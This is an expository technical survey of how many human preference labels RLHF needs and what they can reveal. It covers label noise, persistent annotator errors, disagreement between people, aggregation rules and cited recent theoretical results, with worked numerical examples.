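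Some schemes that deliberately explore do worse than this simple approach. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) examines methods based on optimism, which favour answers whose rewards are uncertain and might be high. Suppose one answer has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. If the learner has not yet tried the good answer, its estimates of how the other two compare with that answer are uncertain, so it favours those two. Because it draws both sides of each comparison from the answers it favours, people keep comparing the two bad answers with each other.

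Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, this can last for a number of rounds exponential in the ratio of the largest possible reward to the weight on the KL penalty. At a ratio of 10 that is 11,000 rounds, and at 20 it is more than 240 million. Comparing each new answer with one from a fixed reference model avoids this problem but can cause another. If the reference model nearly always gives a terrible answer, the new answer nearly always wins, so the labels do not distinguish good answers from excellent ones. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current model with one from the previous round's model. For a fixed list of answers, they prove that the total loss then grows only polynomially with the number of answers and the size of the rewards.

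The largest reported reductions in the number of labels come from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model and 200,000 training prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A set of 100 small networks on top of the reward model predicted the label for every pair of answers, and the algorithm requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. When the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, an early version of this rule chose a pair with one "positive" and one "neutral" answer over a pair in which both answers were "positive". The algorithm updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels. A small constant bonus in the training signal prevented the collapse in performance that occurred with earlier methods of this kind.

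With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting model matched one that used 200,000 labels on answers from the starting model. Asghari and colleagues put earlier gains from active exploration at two- to fivefold, while this reduction was more than tenfold. Part of the reduction came from updating the model as labels arrived, since a version that did so with randomly chosen pairs also clearly beat the conventional approach.

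However, no people took part in the experiment. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, supplied the labels and also judged the final answers. It drew every label from the Bradley–Terry model, so the errors were independent and all the labels came from a single reward function. The experiment is good evidence that choosing which pairs to compare can reduce the number of labels needed under the theory's assumptions, but it is weaker evidence about human annotators.

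Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold reduction in labels, with a million matching the results of a billion. They fitted a curve to each method's results and extended it, which for the conventional method meant extrapolating to about 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the experiment. Together, the two reported reductions imply that the number of labels the conventional method needs grows roughly as the 2.2 power of the number the new method needs. If the true power were 1.8, the reduction at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The theory in *Coverage Improvement* also suggests caution. In its linear setting, the advantage of collecting labels in rounds grows at first but levels off at around C/R², because both methods eventually need labels in proportion to 1/ε².

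The rule for choosing pairs mattered a great deal in Zhou and Biyik's robot experiments, which tested five learning methods on 12 simulated tasks, also with artificial Bradley–Terry labels. Only one rule, which picks the pair whose label has the highest mutual information with the reward parameters, did at least as well as random selection for all five methods. Disagreement, essentially the rule Asghari and colleagues used, did worse than random selection for at least one method.

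Selecting the comparison with the most disagreement can mean choosing a less informative one. Suppose a learner considers two reward functions equally likely. For one pair of answers, one function gives a 45% chance that a person will choose the first answer, and the other gives 55%. For another pair, the chances are 1% and 9%. The disagreement rule selects the first pair because its predictions have the greater variance. But a label on the second pair carries nearly four times as much information about which reward function is right, 0.028 bits against 0.007, because a person choosing the first answer would be strong evidence for the function that gave it a 9% chance.

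Zhou and Biyik also tested the five methods on labels from crowd workers, and none predicted them well. They attribute this to the workers' differing preferences, which their method cannot represent because it assumes a single annotator. Choosing more informative pairs cannot fix this, since no single reward function would fit everyone's labels.

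## Errors that average out and errors that persist

Most of the label counts so far assume independent errors, meaning that a mistake on one label doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. Under that assumption, more labels bring the learner closer to the intended reward. But if annotators make the same mistake every time they see a question, extra labels only give the learner a more precise estimate of the mistaken answer.

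### The cost of random flips

Suppose a label flips with probability p after a person has made a choice, perhaps because they clicked the wrong button. If people choose answer a with probability q, the recorded labels favour it with probability

½ + (1 − 2p)(q − ½).

The flips multiply the distance from an even split by 1 − 2p. To recover q, a learner has to divide by 1 − 2p, which also magnifies the sampling error. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the learner needs roughly 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels to be as accurate as it would be without flips.

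| Flip rate p | Labels favouring the better answer at a gap of 1 | Bits per label at a gap of 1 | 1/(1 − 2p)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 68% | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 59% | 0.025 | 6.25 |
| 0.45 | 52% | 0.0015 | 100 |

A project that needs 10,000 clean labels would need about 16,000 at a flip rate of 0.1 and a million at 0.45.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove an upper bound of this form for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the AI on labels without a separate reward model. For a policy with d parameters, trained on n labels with flip rate p, the estimation error is at most of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2p). Their method counts each label twice, once as recorded and once reversed, with weights of 1.75 and −0.75 when the flip rate is 0.3. Averaged over the flips, this gives the same training signal as clean labels. Zhou, Wu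 and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, report that the earlier bound on the AI's loss shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels. They improve the rate to 1/√n.

The correction works only if the developer knows the flip rate p. If p is 0.1 and the developer ignores it, an answer whose reward is 5 higher will win 89% of its comparisons instead of 99.3%. A Bradley–Terry fit will then rank the two answers correctly but put the gap at 2.1, however many labels there are. Even when p is known, large gaps take many more labels to measure, because accidental flips outnumber the rare genuine votes for the worse answer. By the standard large-sample formula, a flip rate of 0.1 multiplies the labels needed by about 22 for a gap of 5, compared with 1.6 for a gap near zero.

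Chowdhury and colleagues choose p by testing different values on held-out data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate rate for each comparison, rather than a single rate for all, using features such as the lengths of the two answers. When software flips labels to keep each person's real choice private, the rate is known exactly.

Zhou and colleagues also consider an adversary who inspects the data and changes up to a fixed share of the labels, causing errors that do not average out. If the adversary can change 10% of labels, true splits of 60–40 and 40–60 can both appear as 50–50, so no number of labels is enough to determine the direction of a reward gap below about 0.4. They find that corruption does more damage after privacy protection than before it. With a privacy flip rate of 0.3, the same adversary acting afterwards can hide the direction of any gap up to 1.1, because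 the flips have already weakened the signal in the labels.

### Asking the same question again

When errors in the comparisons are independent, a developer can recover the full ranking of a set of answers with high probability by repeating each comparison and taking the majority. According to *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, the number of repeats needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of answers.

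Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, study comparisons that are each wrong with a fixed probability and give the same reply every time they are repeated. Under these conditions, a learner cannot reliably recover a perfect ranking of many answers. Suppose there are 1,000 answers and an error rate of 10%, and the learner already knows the true order except for which answer comes first within each of 500 neighbouring pairs. Comparisons with other answers cannot help, because both members of a pair rank above and below the same ones. The learner has only one reply per pair, so the chance of getting all 500 right is about 1 in 10²³.

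An approximate ranking is still possible because errors on different pairs are independent, so comparing an answer with many others shows roughly where it belongs. For error rates below 25%, Geissmann and colleagues give an algorithm that, with high probability, puts every answer within order log N of its true position, where N is the number of answers. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better order of accuracy. For errors of this kind, a developer should use labels on new pairs instead of repeats.

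Treating an annotator's errors on different pairs as independent is a strong assumption. An annotator who is impressed by confident writing will make related mistakes on thousands of pairs, and labeling more pairs will not cancel them out.

### Several explanations for the same labels

Xing's model gives the log-odds of choosing an answer as η + β × (reward gap), where β is the attention multiplier and η is a default unrelated to the gap. Labels reveal only the total. If people choose answer a 62% of the time, the log-odds are 0.5, and all of these explanations fit:

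| Explanation | Reward gap | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a is slightly better | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer a is much better, but few people notice why | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The answers are equally good, but people like the style of a | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer a is worse, but its style outweighs the flaw | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Xing proves that the same freedom exists for any set of comparisons. For any rewards and attention multipliers, some set of defaults reproduces every choice probability exactly. More labels of the same kind make the estimated probabilities more precise but don't help distinguish between explanations that produce the same probabilities. A larger reward model doesn't help either. A prior can favour some of these explanations over others, but the labels don't change which ones.

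The theorem allows a different default for every pair, though people's defaults probably vary less than that. If defaults are zero, the majority chooses the better answer in every pair, and only the sizes of the gaps between answers are lost. If attention is also the same for every pair, the fitted rewards are correct up to their scale. Developers can remove some defaults by design. For example, showing each pair in both orders cancels a preference for whichever answer comes first.

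A preference for confident or familiar writing is harder to remove, because it favors the same answer wherever that answer appears on the screen. Suppose each answer has an appeal that adds to its log-odds in every comparison, and attention is constant. Xing shows that a Bradley–Terry model then fits the labels perfectly, with scores equal to β times the reward plus the appeal. Nothing in the labels shows that part of the score is not reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes the same point about reward models in general, that a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one at any sample size.

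Separating the explanations requires a different kind of evidence. In the experiment with tilted bars, response times carried information that choices did not about the size of a difference. Xing also found that each extra second of looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, about the same as the effect of one level of quality. Looking longer may not cause the choice, since people may look longer at an option they are already about to choose.

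Another approach is to change what people experience and observe how they respond. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly picks among options and learns from the results, while an AI sees only the picks. Suppose one option works half the time, but the user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. To the user, it seems to work 70% of the time. If the same distortion applies to every option, this user behaves exactly like an unbiased user with the same starting beliefs whose options really work as often as the biased user thinks they do. The AI can do no better than guess which user it has, however many picks it sees.

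Biechy and colleagues then let the AI make an option fail several times in a row. A user with confirmation bias discounts failures more heavily the more they trust an option, so they keep choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. If the user is confident enough at the start, a finite run of failures can distinguish the two types of user with any desired reliability. The test cannot distinguish an unbiased user from one who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure, because both react to forced failures in the same way. In a labeling project, the nearest equivalent would be to plant a known error in an answer and count how many annotators notice it.

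### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can make a Bradley–Terry fit put two answers in the wrong order even when there are no defaults and most people choose correctly on every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. B and C might be near-copies, so the flaw in C is easy to spot, while A takes a different approach that is hard to compare with either. The table uses one of the scales at which Xing reports the reversal, and the fit was solved numerically for equal numbers of labels on each pair.

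| Pair | Reward gap | β | Observed log-odds | People choosing the better answer | Prediction of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so an AI trained on them would prefer B, although A wins both its comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add along a chain. If A beats B by 0.4 log-odds and B beats C by 2.0, A should beat C by 2.4, but the observed figure is 0.4. No set of rewards fits all three numbers, so the fit spreads the error across the pairs and gets each prediction wrong by 13 percentage points. People's strong preference for B over C raises B's reward, while beating C raises A's reward less because people barely notice how much better A is.

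More labels would only make the fit converge on the wrong order. The result also depends on how often the developer asks about each pair. In Xing's approximation for small log-odds, A comes out ahead if people compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. Counting majorities puts A first, so the labels contain the right answer. The reversal is therefore a failure of the Bradley–Terry fit, not an information-theoretic limit, though developers who rely on that fit would still make the mistake.

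### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

If attention varies this way in practice, log-odds from real comparisons should fail to add up. Xing tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two AI models and pick the better one. The items are models, so each pair combines votes on many prompts. Xing started with 57,477 comparisons, removed ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest group of models connected by the remaining pairs. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

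Xing split the observed log-odds into a part that one score per model can reproduce and a cyclic part that no scores can. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the total weighted sum of squares. Some of this must be sampling noise, so Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and simulated new votes from it 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was rarely as high as in the real data (p = 0.008).

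The result is fairly robust. It remained significant when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100, but weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side. The practical effect looks small. The best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 after allowing for noise.

Limited attention is one possible cause. Xing points out that pooling votes from different people and prompts can also create cycles. Suppose half of the prompts ask for code and half for poetry. Models A, B and C have rewards of 3, 0 and 0 on code, and 3, 3 and 0 on poetry. The votes on each type of prompt fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In the pooled votes, A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Under a single Bradley–Terry model, A should then beat C about 88% of the time, but it does so 95% of the time.

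Splitting the votes by subject does not show what caused the excess. It was largest on coding prompts, with a cyclic share of 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, which is consistent with code being hard to judge. But that difference was not significant on its own, and there was no excess on mathematical prompts, which also take effort to check. A test for cycles would miss a shared liking for confident writing, because that bias fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

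### "Murphy's Laws" and unreliable prompts

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, uses Le Cam's two-candidate method to study feedback that is unreliable on a small share of prompts. Call these the hard prompts and their share h. Two possible worlds have the same rewards except on hard prompts, where the better answer in one world is the worse answer in the other. Choosing the wrong world's policy costs G in average reward. Labels on all other prompts are fair coin flips. On hard prompts they lean one way or the other by a small amount s, so that one answer gets a share ½ + s of the votes. If a learner sees n prompts and requests at most one label for each, its worst-case loss is at least

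(G/4) × exp(−n × h × k), where k = 2s × ln((1 + 2s)/(1 − 2s)).

If 1% of prompts are hard and the labels on them split 60–40, the learner needs at least about 4,000 prompts to bring the loss down to 1% of G. The paper's subtitle is "Why the Gap Always Wins", but this bound falls exponentially as the number of labels grows, so it proves only that learning about rare prompts takes many labels, not that it is impossible.

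Gaikwad then supposes that the developer has a "calibration oracle", which flags hard prompts. In the same example, a majority vote over 230 labels on flagged prompts is enough, although the developer has to search about 23,000 prompts to find that many flagged ones. Without the flag, a majority vote over all prompts would need about 2.3 million labels for the same guarantee, because 99 in 100 labels would be coin flips. If the flag catches only half of the hard prompts, the search takes twice as long. The lower bound does not prove that a flag is necessary, because it also covers learners that already know which prompts are hard.

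The construction has a more serious problem. In Gaikwad's wording, labels on hard prompts favour the truly better answer with probability ½ + s in one world and ½ − s in the other. Suppose s = 0.1 and answer 1 is better in the first world, so it gets 60% of the votes. In the second world answer 2 is better and gets 40%, so answer 1 again gets 60%. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so no number of labels would be enough to tell the worlds apart, with or without the flag. The bound and the majority test both require the labels to favour different answers in the two worlds. That happens if people favour the better answer 60% of the time in both, but then their errors are random rather than systematic.

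In the literal version, the error persists, so more labels from the same people don't help on flagged prompts. The flag is instead useful for choosing which prompts to give to someone else. The two worlds differ by only one bit, so 11 independent labels from specialists who are right 73% of the time would identify the right world 95% of the time.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) tests a related practical method. When a language model detects a bias in a comparison, the method changes how consistent it assumes people are on that comparison, rather than assuming the same consistency throughout. This improved the learned rewards even when detection was imperfect. The paper warns of paternalism, since the language model can overrule what people explicitly said. Giving suspect labels less weight limits the harm they do, but it doesn't supply the information they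 lack.

### One judgment behind many labels

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that more labels alone cannot lower the risk of error. Cao models feedback as a chain in which a person's values shape an internal judgment, and the judgment shapes the label. Each stage can carry only limited information, so by the data processing inequality, the label cannot carry more information about the values than the narrower stage allows. Cao calls this limit the capacity and uses it in Fano's bound in place of the total information in the labels. For 1,024 candidate rewards and a capacity of 0.36 bits, any method must guess wrong at least 86% of the time. This version of the bound does not depend on the number of labels.

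The number of labels is missing from the bound because the theorem is about guessing a target from a single feedback signal. If 23 labels each carry up to 0.36 bits about the same reward, their combined capacity is up to 8.3 bits and the bound falls to 7%. Another part of Cao's paper considers many labels, and their information adds up, but each label has its own target. The theorem applies unchanged when an assistant has to act on one ambiguous message from a user. RLHF uses many labels to learn one reward function, so whether a limit remains depends on how those labels are produced.

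Suppose a person forms one judgment and all n labels come from it:

intended reward → judgment → label 1, label 2, …, label n.

The data processing inequality applies to the whole record of labels. Together, the labels cannot carry more information about the reward than the judgment does, so Cao's bound holds for any number of labels. In the earlier example with ten features that people either want or do not want, an annotator's judgment might cover only four. With unlimited labels, a learner can find out those four preferences, but it has to guess the other six, so it has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all ten right.

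Now suppose that each label comes from a new judgment. Each annotator independently picks four features at random, checks them and reports on them. After ten annotators, there is a 94% chance that together they have checked every feature. Each judgment is as limited as before, but information accumulates because different judgments miss different features. If the judgments are independent given the reward, the limit on their total information is the sum of their separate limits.

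The same contrast appears when people compare a single pair of answers. If one person is right with probability 84% and never changes their mind, asking them 100 times yields 0.36 bits in total, and the majority of their replies is still right only 84% of the time. If 11 people with the same accuracy make independent errors, the majority is right 99.6% of the time.

Using different annotators does not guarantee new information. If spotting an invented quotation requires specialist knowledge that none of them has, they will all miss it, even when each judges separately. More information can come only from something that changes their judgments, such as a fact-checking tool or an annotator with different expertise.

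AI judges make this a practical concern, because one model with fixed weights can label millions of pairs. The model may have learned a lot about what people want, so the limit may be high, but labeling more pairs cannot raise it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines many labels from an AI judge with fewer, reliable human labels, which it uses to correct the judge's bias. The AI labels reduce random error, but only the human labels provide information about where the judge differs from people.

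## When annotators want different things

Two people who compare the same answers may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things. More labels will correct a mistake. But when people want different things, no single reward function expresses both people's wishes, and an AI that gives everyone the same answer has to favour some of them. What labels can achieve then depends on whether developers know who gave each one, and on how they weigh one person's wishes against another's.

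### Noise and lasting disagreement

Suppose 1,000 people each compare two answers once and split 500 to 500. They may all find the answers about equally good and would choose at random if asked again, or half may always prefer one answer and half the other. One vote each from another million people would also split about evenly in both cases, so it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that asking the same person twice separates the two cases. Labels from two people can differ because of noise or because of a lasting difference between them. Two labels from one person can differ only because of noise. Subtracting one rate of disagreement from the other gives

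(chance that two people disagree) − (chance that one person gives different labels on two occasions) = τ/2,

where τ measures persistent disagreement. It is four times the variance, across people, of the probability of choosing the first answer, and it runs from 0 to 1.

| Source of the 50–50 vote | Two people disagree | One person gives different labels | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
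| Half choose the first answer 75% of the time, half 25% | 50% | 37.5% | 0.25 |
| Half always choose the first answer, half always the second | 50% | 0% | 1 |

A vote can also split evenly because annotators have no preference but must pick an answer. Researchers cannot distinguish this from random choice by repeating the question, but they can by offering a "no preference" option.

The guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove requires about 3,800 repeated judgments and 15,300 ordinary ones to decide, with 95% confidence, whether τ for one pair of answers is above or below a threshold 0.2 away. By the standard large-sample formula, about 100 repeats should be enough for an evenly split pair. The identity also holds for averages over many pairs, so a developer could estimate how much of the disagreement in a dataset lasts by repeating one question on each of a few hundred pairs.

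The method assumes that a person's two labels are independent given their preferences. People who remember their first choice may repeat it, which would make τ too high. A high τ also doesn't prove that people have different values, because τ rises when an annotator makes the same mistake every time or when annotators read the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Clearer instructions might remove that disagreement.

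Few projects publish repeated judgments by the same person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If people have settled preferences and err independently, 68% self-agreement means each judgment matches the settled preference about 80% of the time. The sample is small. Because the answers drew on each participant's own memories and past queries, there is also no comparable rate of disagreement between people to put into the identity.

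### How much annotators disagree

Disagreement between annotators is much better documented. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators gave each answer in about 12,000 pairs a score from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively.

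Much of the disagreement in these counts could be noise. Four annotators who want the same thing, but each err independently on 12% of pairs, would produce split votes on about 40% of them. The comparison is rough because MultiPref allowed ties, but it shows that frequent split votes are weak evidence of different preferences.

Zhang and colleagues also read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes to them, sometimes several to a pair. Answer length was a cause in 38% of the sampled MultiPref pairs and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preference rather than mistakes. That is plausible for a choice between a 356-word and a 53-word reply about necklaces. But even when annotators have a good reason to disagree, only repeated judgments could show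 whether each would make the same choice again.

Reward models largely fail to reflect disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 ratings. It predicted an average difference of 1.57 points between answers when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points when they strongly preferred opposite answers.

Inconsistent annotators can also change the result if they lean in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from data on harmful content, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing part of a small panel would flip some close verdicts by chance, but the researchers find that the inconsistency is systematic. If so, collecting more labels from similar annotators would preserve the bias.

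Some apparent disagreement may come from forcing a choice between two acceptable answers. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians marked answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging three answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of prompts, at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority. For instance, the year of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

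The 79% figure is weak evidence of shared cultural viewpoints, though. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The evidence for shared viewpoints comes from the reasons participants wrote down. The figure does show that picking one winner per prompt discards many answers that most people would accept.

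### When the vote and the average reward conflict

If people want different things, a natural goal is to maximise the average reward across the population. But a majority can vote for the answer with the lower average reward, because a vote records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two answers, one plain and one with a joke. Ninety per cent of people give the plain answer a reward of 0.5 and the joke a reward of 1. The other 10% also give the plain answer 0.5, but they find the joke offensive and give it −10. The average reward is 0.5 for the plain answer and −0.1 for the joke.

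Under the Bradley–Terry model, members of the majority choose the joke 62% of the time, and members of the minority almost never do. The joke therefore gets 56% of the votes. A Bradley–Terry fit to those votes scores the joke 0.24 higher than the plain answer, although the plain answer is ahead by 0.6 when averaged over annotators. More labels would only make the estimate of 0.24 more precise.

With more than two answers, the result also depends on which comparisons developers collect. Shirali and colleagues prove that training an AI directly on unlimited anonymous labels ranks answers by their Borda count, which is how often each answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. They say similar conclusions apply to RLHF with a separate reward model. In one of their examples, a third of people love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third mildly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries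 each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win about 50.3% of comparisons against either of the others, so the trained AI ranks them first.

The Borda ranking can change when developers draw the alternatives differently, even if every answer appears often enough. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136. An option's average reward does not depend on how often options appear.

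### Why anonymous labels are not enough

A population in which everyone preferred the joke by 0.24 would also give it 56% of the votes. The joke has the higher average reward in that population, but the plain answer does in the mixed population. Anonymous labels from the two populations have the same distribution, so no number of them is enough to determine which answer has the higher average reward.

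Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that each label comes from a random person whose identity nobody records, that there are at least two answers and two types of people, and that choice probabilities change continuously with the reward gap. A learning method only has to rank the answers correctly by average reward slightly more often than chance. The number of labels it uses may depend on the average rewards, but not on how rewards vary between people, which the developer doesn't know.

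The simplest of the three proofs starts with any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by 10, and adds indifferent people until the original population makes up a tenth of the total. The average rewards stay the same, but nine in ten labels are now coin flips. If everyone originally had a reward gap of 1 between the two answers, the better answer's share of the vote falls from 73% to 55%. With a factor of 100 it falls to 50.5%, and as the factor grows, the labels become indistinguishable from coin flips.

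A method that worked for every population would therefore have to produce the right ranking from coin flips, whatever that ranking was. K answers have K! possible rankings, and the method would have to output each one with probability above 1/K!. This is impossible, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

This proof requires unbounded rewards, which no real population has. The joke example shows that the problem remains when rewards are bounded, but the bound limits how much worse the winning answer can be. If nobody's reward gap is larger than 1, the Bradley–Terry curve is almost straight over that range, so the share of votes closely follows the average gap. The winning answer's average reward can then be at most about 0.02 lower than the other answer's. If gaps can be as large as 5, it can be more than 1 lower. Anonymous labels are therefore a reasonable guide to average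 reward when everyone's preferences are mild, but a poor one when a few people feel strongly.

### What information about annotators restores

If developers record who gave each label, they can measure some of the variation between people. Shirali and colleagues show that two labels from each person are enough to estimate, at least approximately, how much reward gaps vary, and they use this estimate to correct the fit. In a simulation with three groups, the correction moved the AI's choices towards the answers with the highest average reward.

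But the correction assumes that people's rewards are not too far apart. In the joke example, applying it to the ordinary fit moves the joke's estimated lead from 0.24 to 0.28, further from the true value of −0.6. Two labels per person are enough to estimate the average and spread of people's choice probabilities, but not how strongly the minority feels, because someone with a gap of −10 would almost always give the same two labels as someone with a gap of −5.

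Developers can recover the average reward exactly, given enough labels, if they know which group each annotator belongs to and every group labels every pair. Suppose four equally common groups have reward gaps of 2, 2, 2 and −7 between a first and a second answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first answer gets 66% of the votes, although the average gap of −0.25 favors the second. To recover that average, developers can sample one person from each group and keep only the cases in which all four agree. In those cases, the log-odds that they chose the first answer equal the sum of the four gaps, which is −1. Dividing by four gives −0.25.

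The drawback is that all four agree only about once in 430 tries. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, a broad class of methods that train the AI directly on such labels can reach the right answer only by discarding every case with a disagreement. They tested the approach on a chatbot dataset with simulated labels from three groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. Reward models trained on unanimous labels matched the average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, versus 89.6% for those trained on anonymous labels. The simulation kept drawing labels for each pair until the groups agreed, which would be expensive with human annotators.

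Training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the results uses all the labels. This multiplies the number of labels needed by the number of groups if the groups have nothing in common, and by less if they share features. Strong preferences also take many labels to measure, as with the dangerous medicine answer. If the fourth group's gap were −5 instead of −7, the average would be +0.25 and the first answer would be better. Distinguishing −5 from −7 takes hundreds of labels from that group alone.

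### Does everyone have to agree?

Some theoretical work suggests that serving many people is difficult for a more basic reason. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies N agents, some human and some AI, who start with different information. They exchange messages until, for each of T tasks, every two agents have nearly the same expectation of some quantity, such as how well a plan will work. If they must agree to within ε with high probability, the paper's lower bound on communication is of order

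T × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

The proof uses a hard case in which each agent privately holds a random number between 0 and 1, and the quantity they must agree on is half the sum of all the numbers. For two agents to agree to within ε, one has to learn the other's number to about log₂(1/ε) binary digits. Nayebi adds this up over every pair of agents, which gives the factor of N². The factor of T comes from using separate numbers for each task.

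However, adding up the pairs counts the same message many times. Suppose 1,000 people each send the first six binary digits of their number to a coordinator, who adds them up and sends everyone the total. Each person then replaces their own rounded number in the total with the exact one. Any two people's expectations now differ by less than 0.01, and the exchange takes about 22,000 bits. Counting between five and six bits for each of the 499,500 pairs would give about 2.8 million bits. With a coordinator, the number of bits grows roughly in proportion to N. It grows with N² only if every pair has to talk separately.

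The factor of T depends on the tasks being unrelated. If the same d parameters determine what people want in many tasks, labels from one task also help with the others.

It is also unclear why alignment would require every pair of people to agree. Nayebi's agents all try to estimate the same quantity, and their estimates differ because they have different information. People with different tastes could share everything they know and still prefer different answers. An AI that aims for the highest average reward needs a good sample of people, but it doesn't need them to agree. In the joke example, the reward gaps of about 465 randomly chosen people would be enough to estimate the average gap to within 0.3 with 95% confidence, whether the population was a million or a billion.

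### The RLHF trilemma

In *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) describe an "alignment trilemma". They argue that no RLHF system can at once represent a large and diverse population, withstand manipulation and changing conditions, and remain practical to train. According to the paper, the number of operations needed to achieve the first two goals doubles with each additional feature of the context. Fifty yes/no features give about 10¹⁵ possible contexts. The paper doesn't fully prove the trilemma, and the researchers say that their "complexity sketches" may overstate the computation required in particular settings.

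The formal definitions are less demanding than this conclusion suggests. Sahoo and colleagues call a system representative if its estimate of how much people value it on average is within ε of the true average. If people rate the system from 0 to 1, a random sample of about 18,400 people is enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population. The paper calls a system robust if it performs acceptably under nearly all disturbances drawn from some distribution. About 3,000 random tests without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

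The exponential bound comes from two stronger premises. The first is that knowing what people want in one context doesn't help predict what they want in another. Few rewards are like that, and no method could learn such a reward from a feasible number of labels, even if everyone agreed. The second is that the system must do as well as possible under the worst disturbance anyone could devise. This premise is more reasonable because attackers look for the cases that random tests miss, but designers can limit it to realistic attacks.

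A simpler conflict between representing minorities and resisting manipulation would remain even with unlimited computing power. In the joke example, 10% of people nearly always vote against the joke because it offends them. An attacker who controlled 10% of the labels could produce the same votes. A method that uses only the labels would have to treat the attacker and the offended minority the same way, whether it counted their votes or discarded them. Developers can avoid this only with information beyond the labels, such as verified identities or a sample of annotators that an attacker cannot join.

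### Choosing an aggregation rule

Even if developers knew everyone's reward function exactly, they would still have to decide how to combine those functions. In this example, three groups judge a formal, a friendly and a neutral answer to the same request.

| | Formal | Friendly | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (60% of people) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Group 2 (30%) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Group 3 (10%) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
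| Average reward | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Lowest reward for any group | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The formal answer wins a majority vote, the friendly one has the highest average reward, and the neutral one is best for whoever is worst off. More labels cannot settle which of these three rules is right, because the rules select different answers even when the rewards are fully known.

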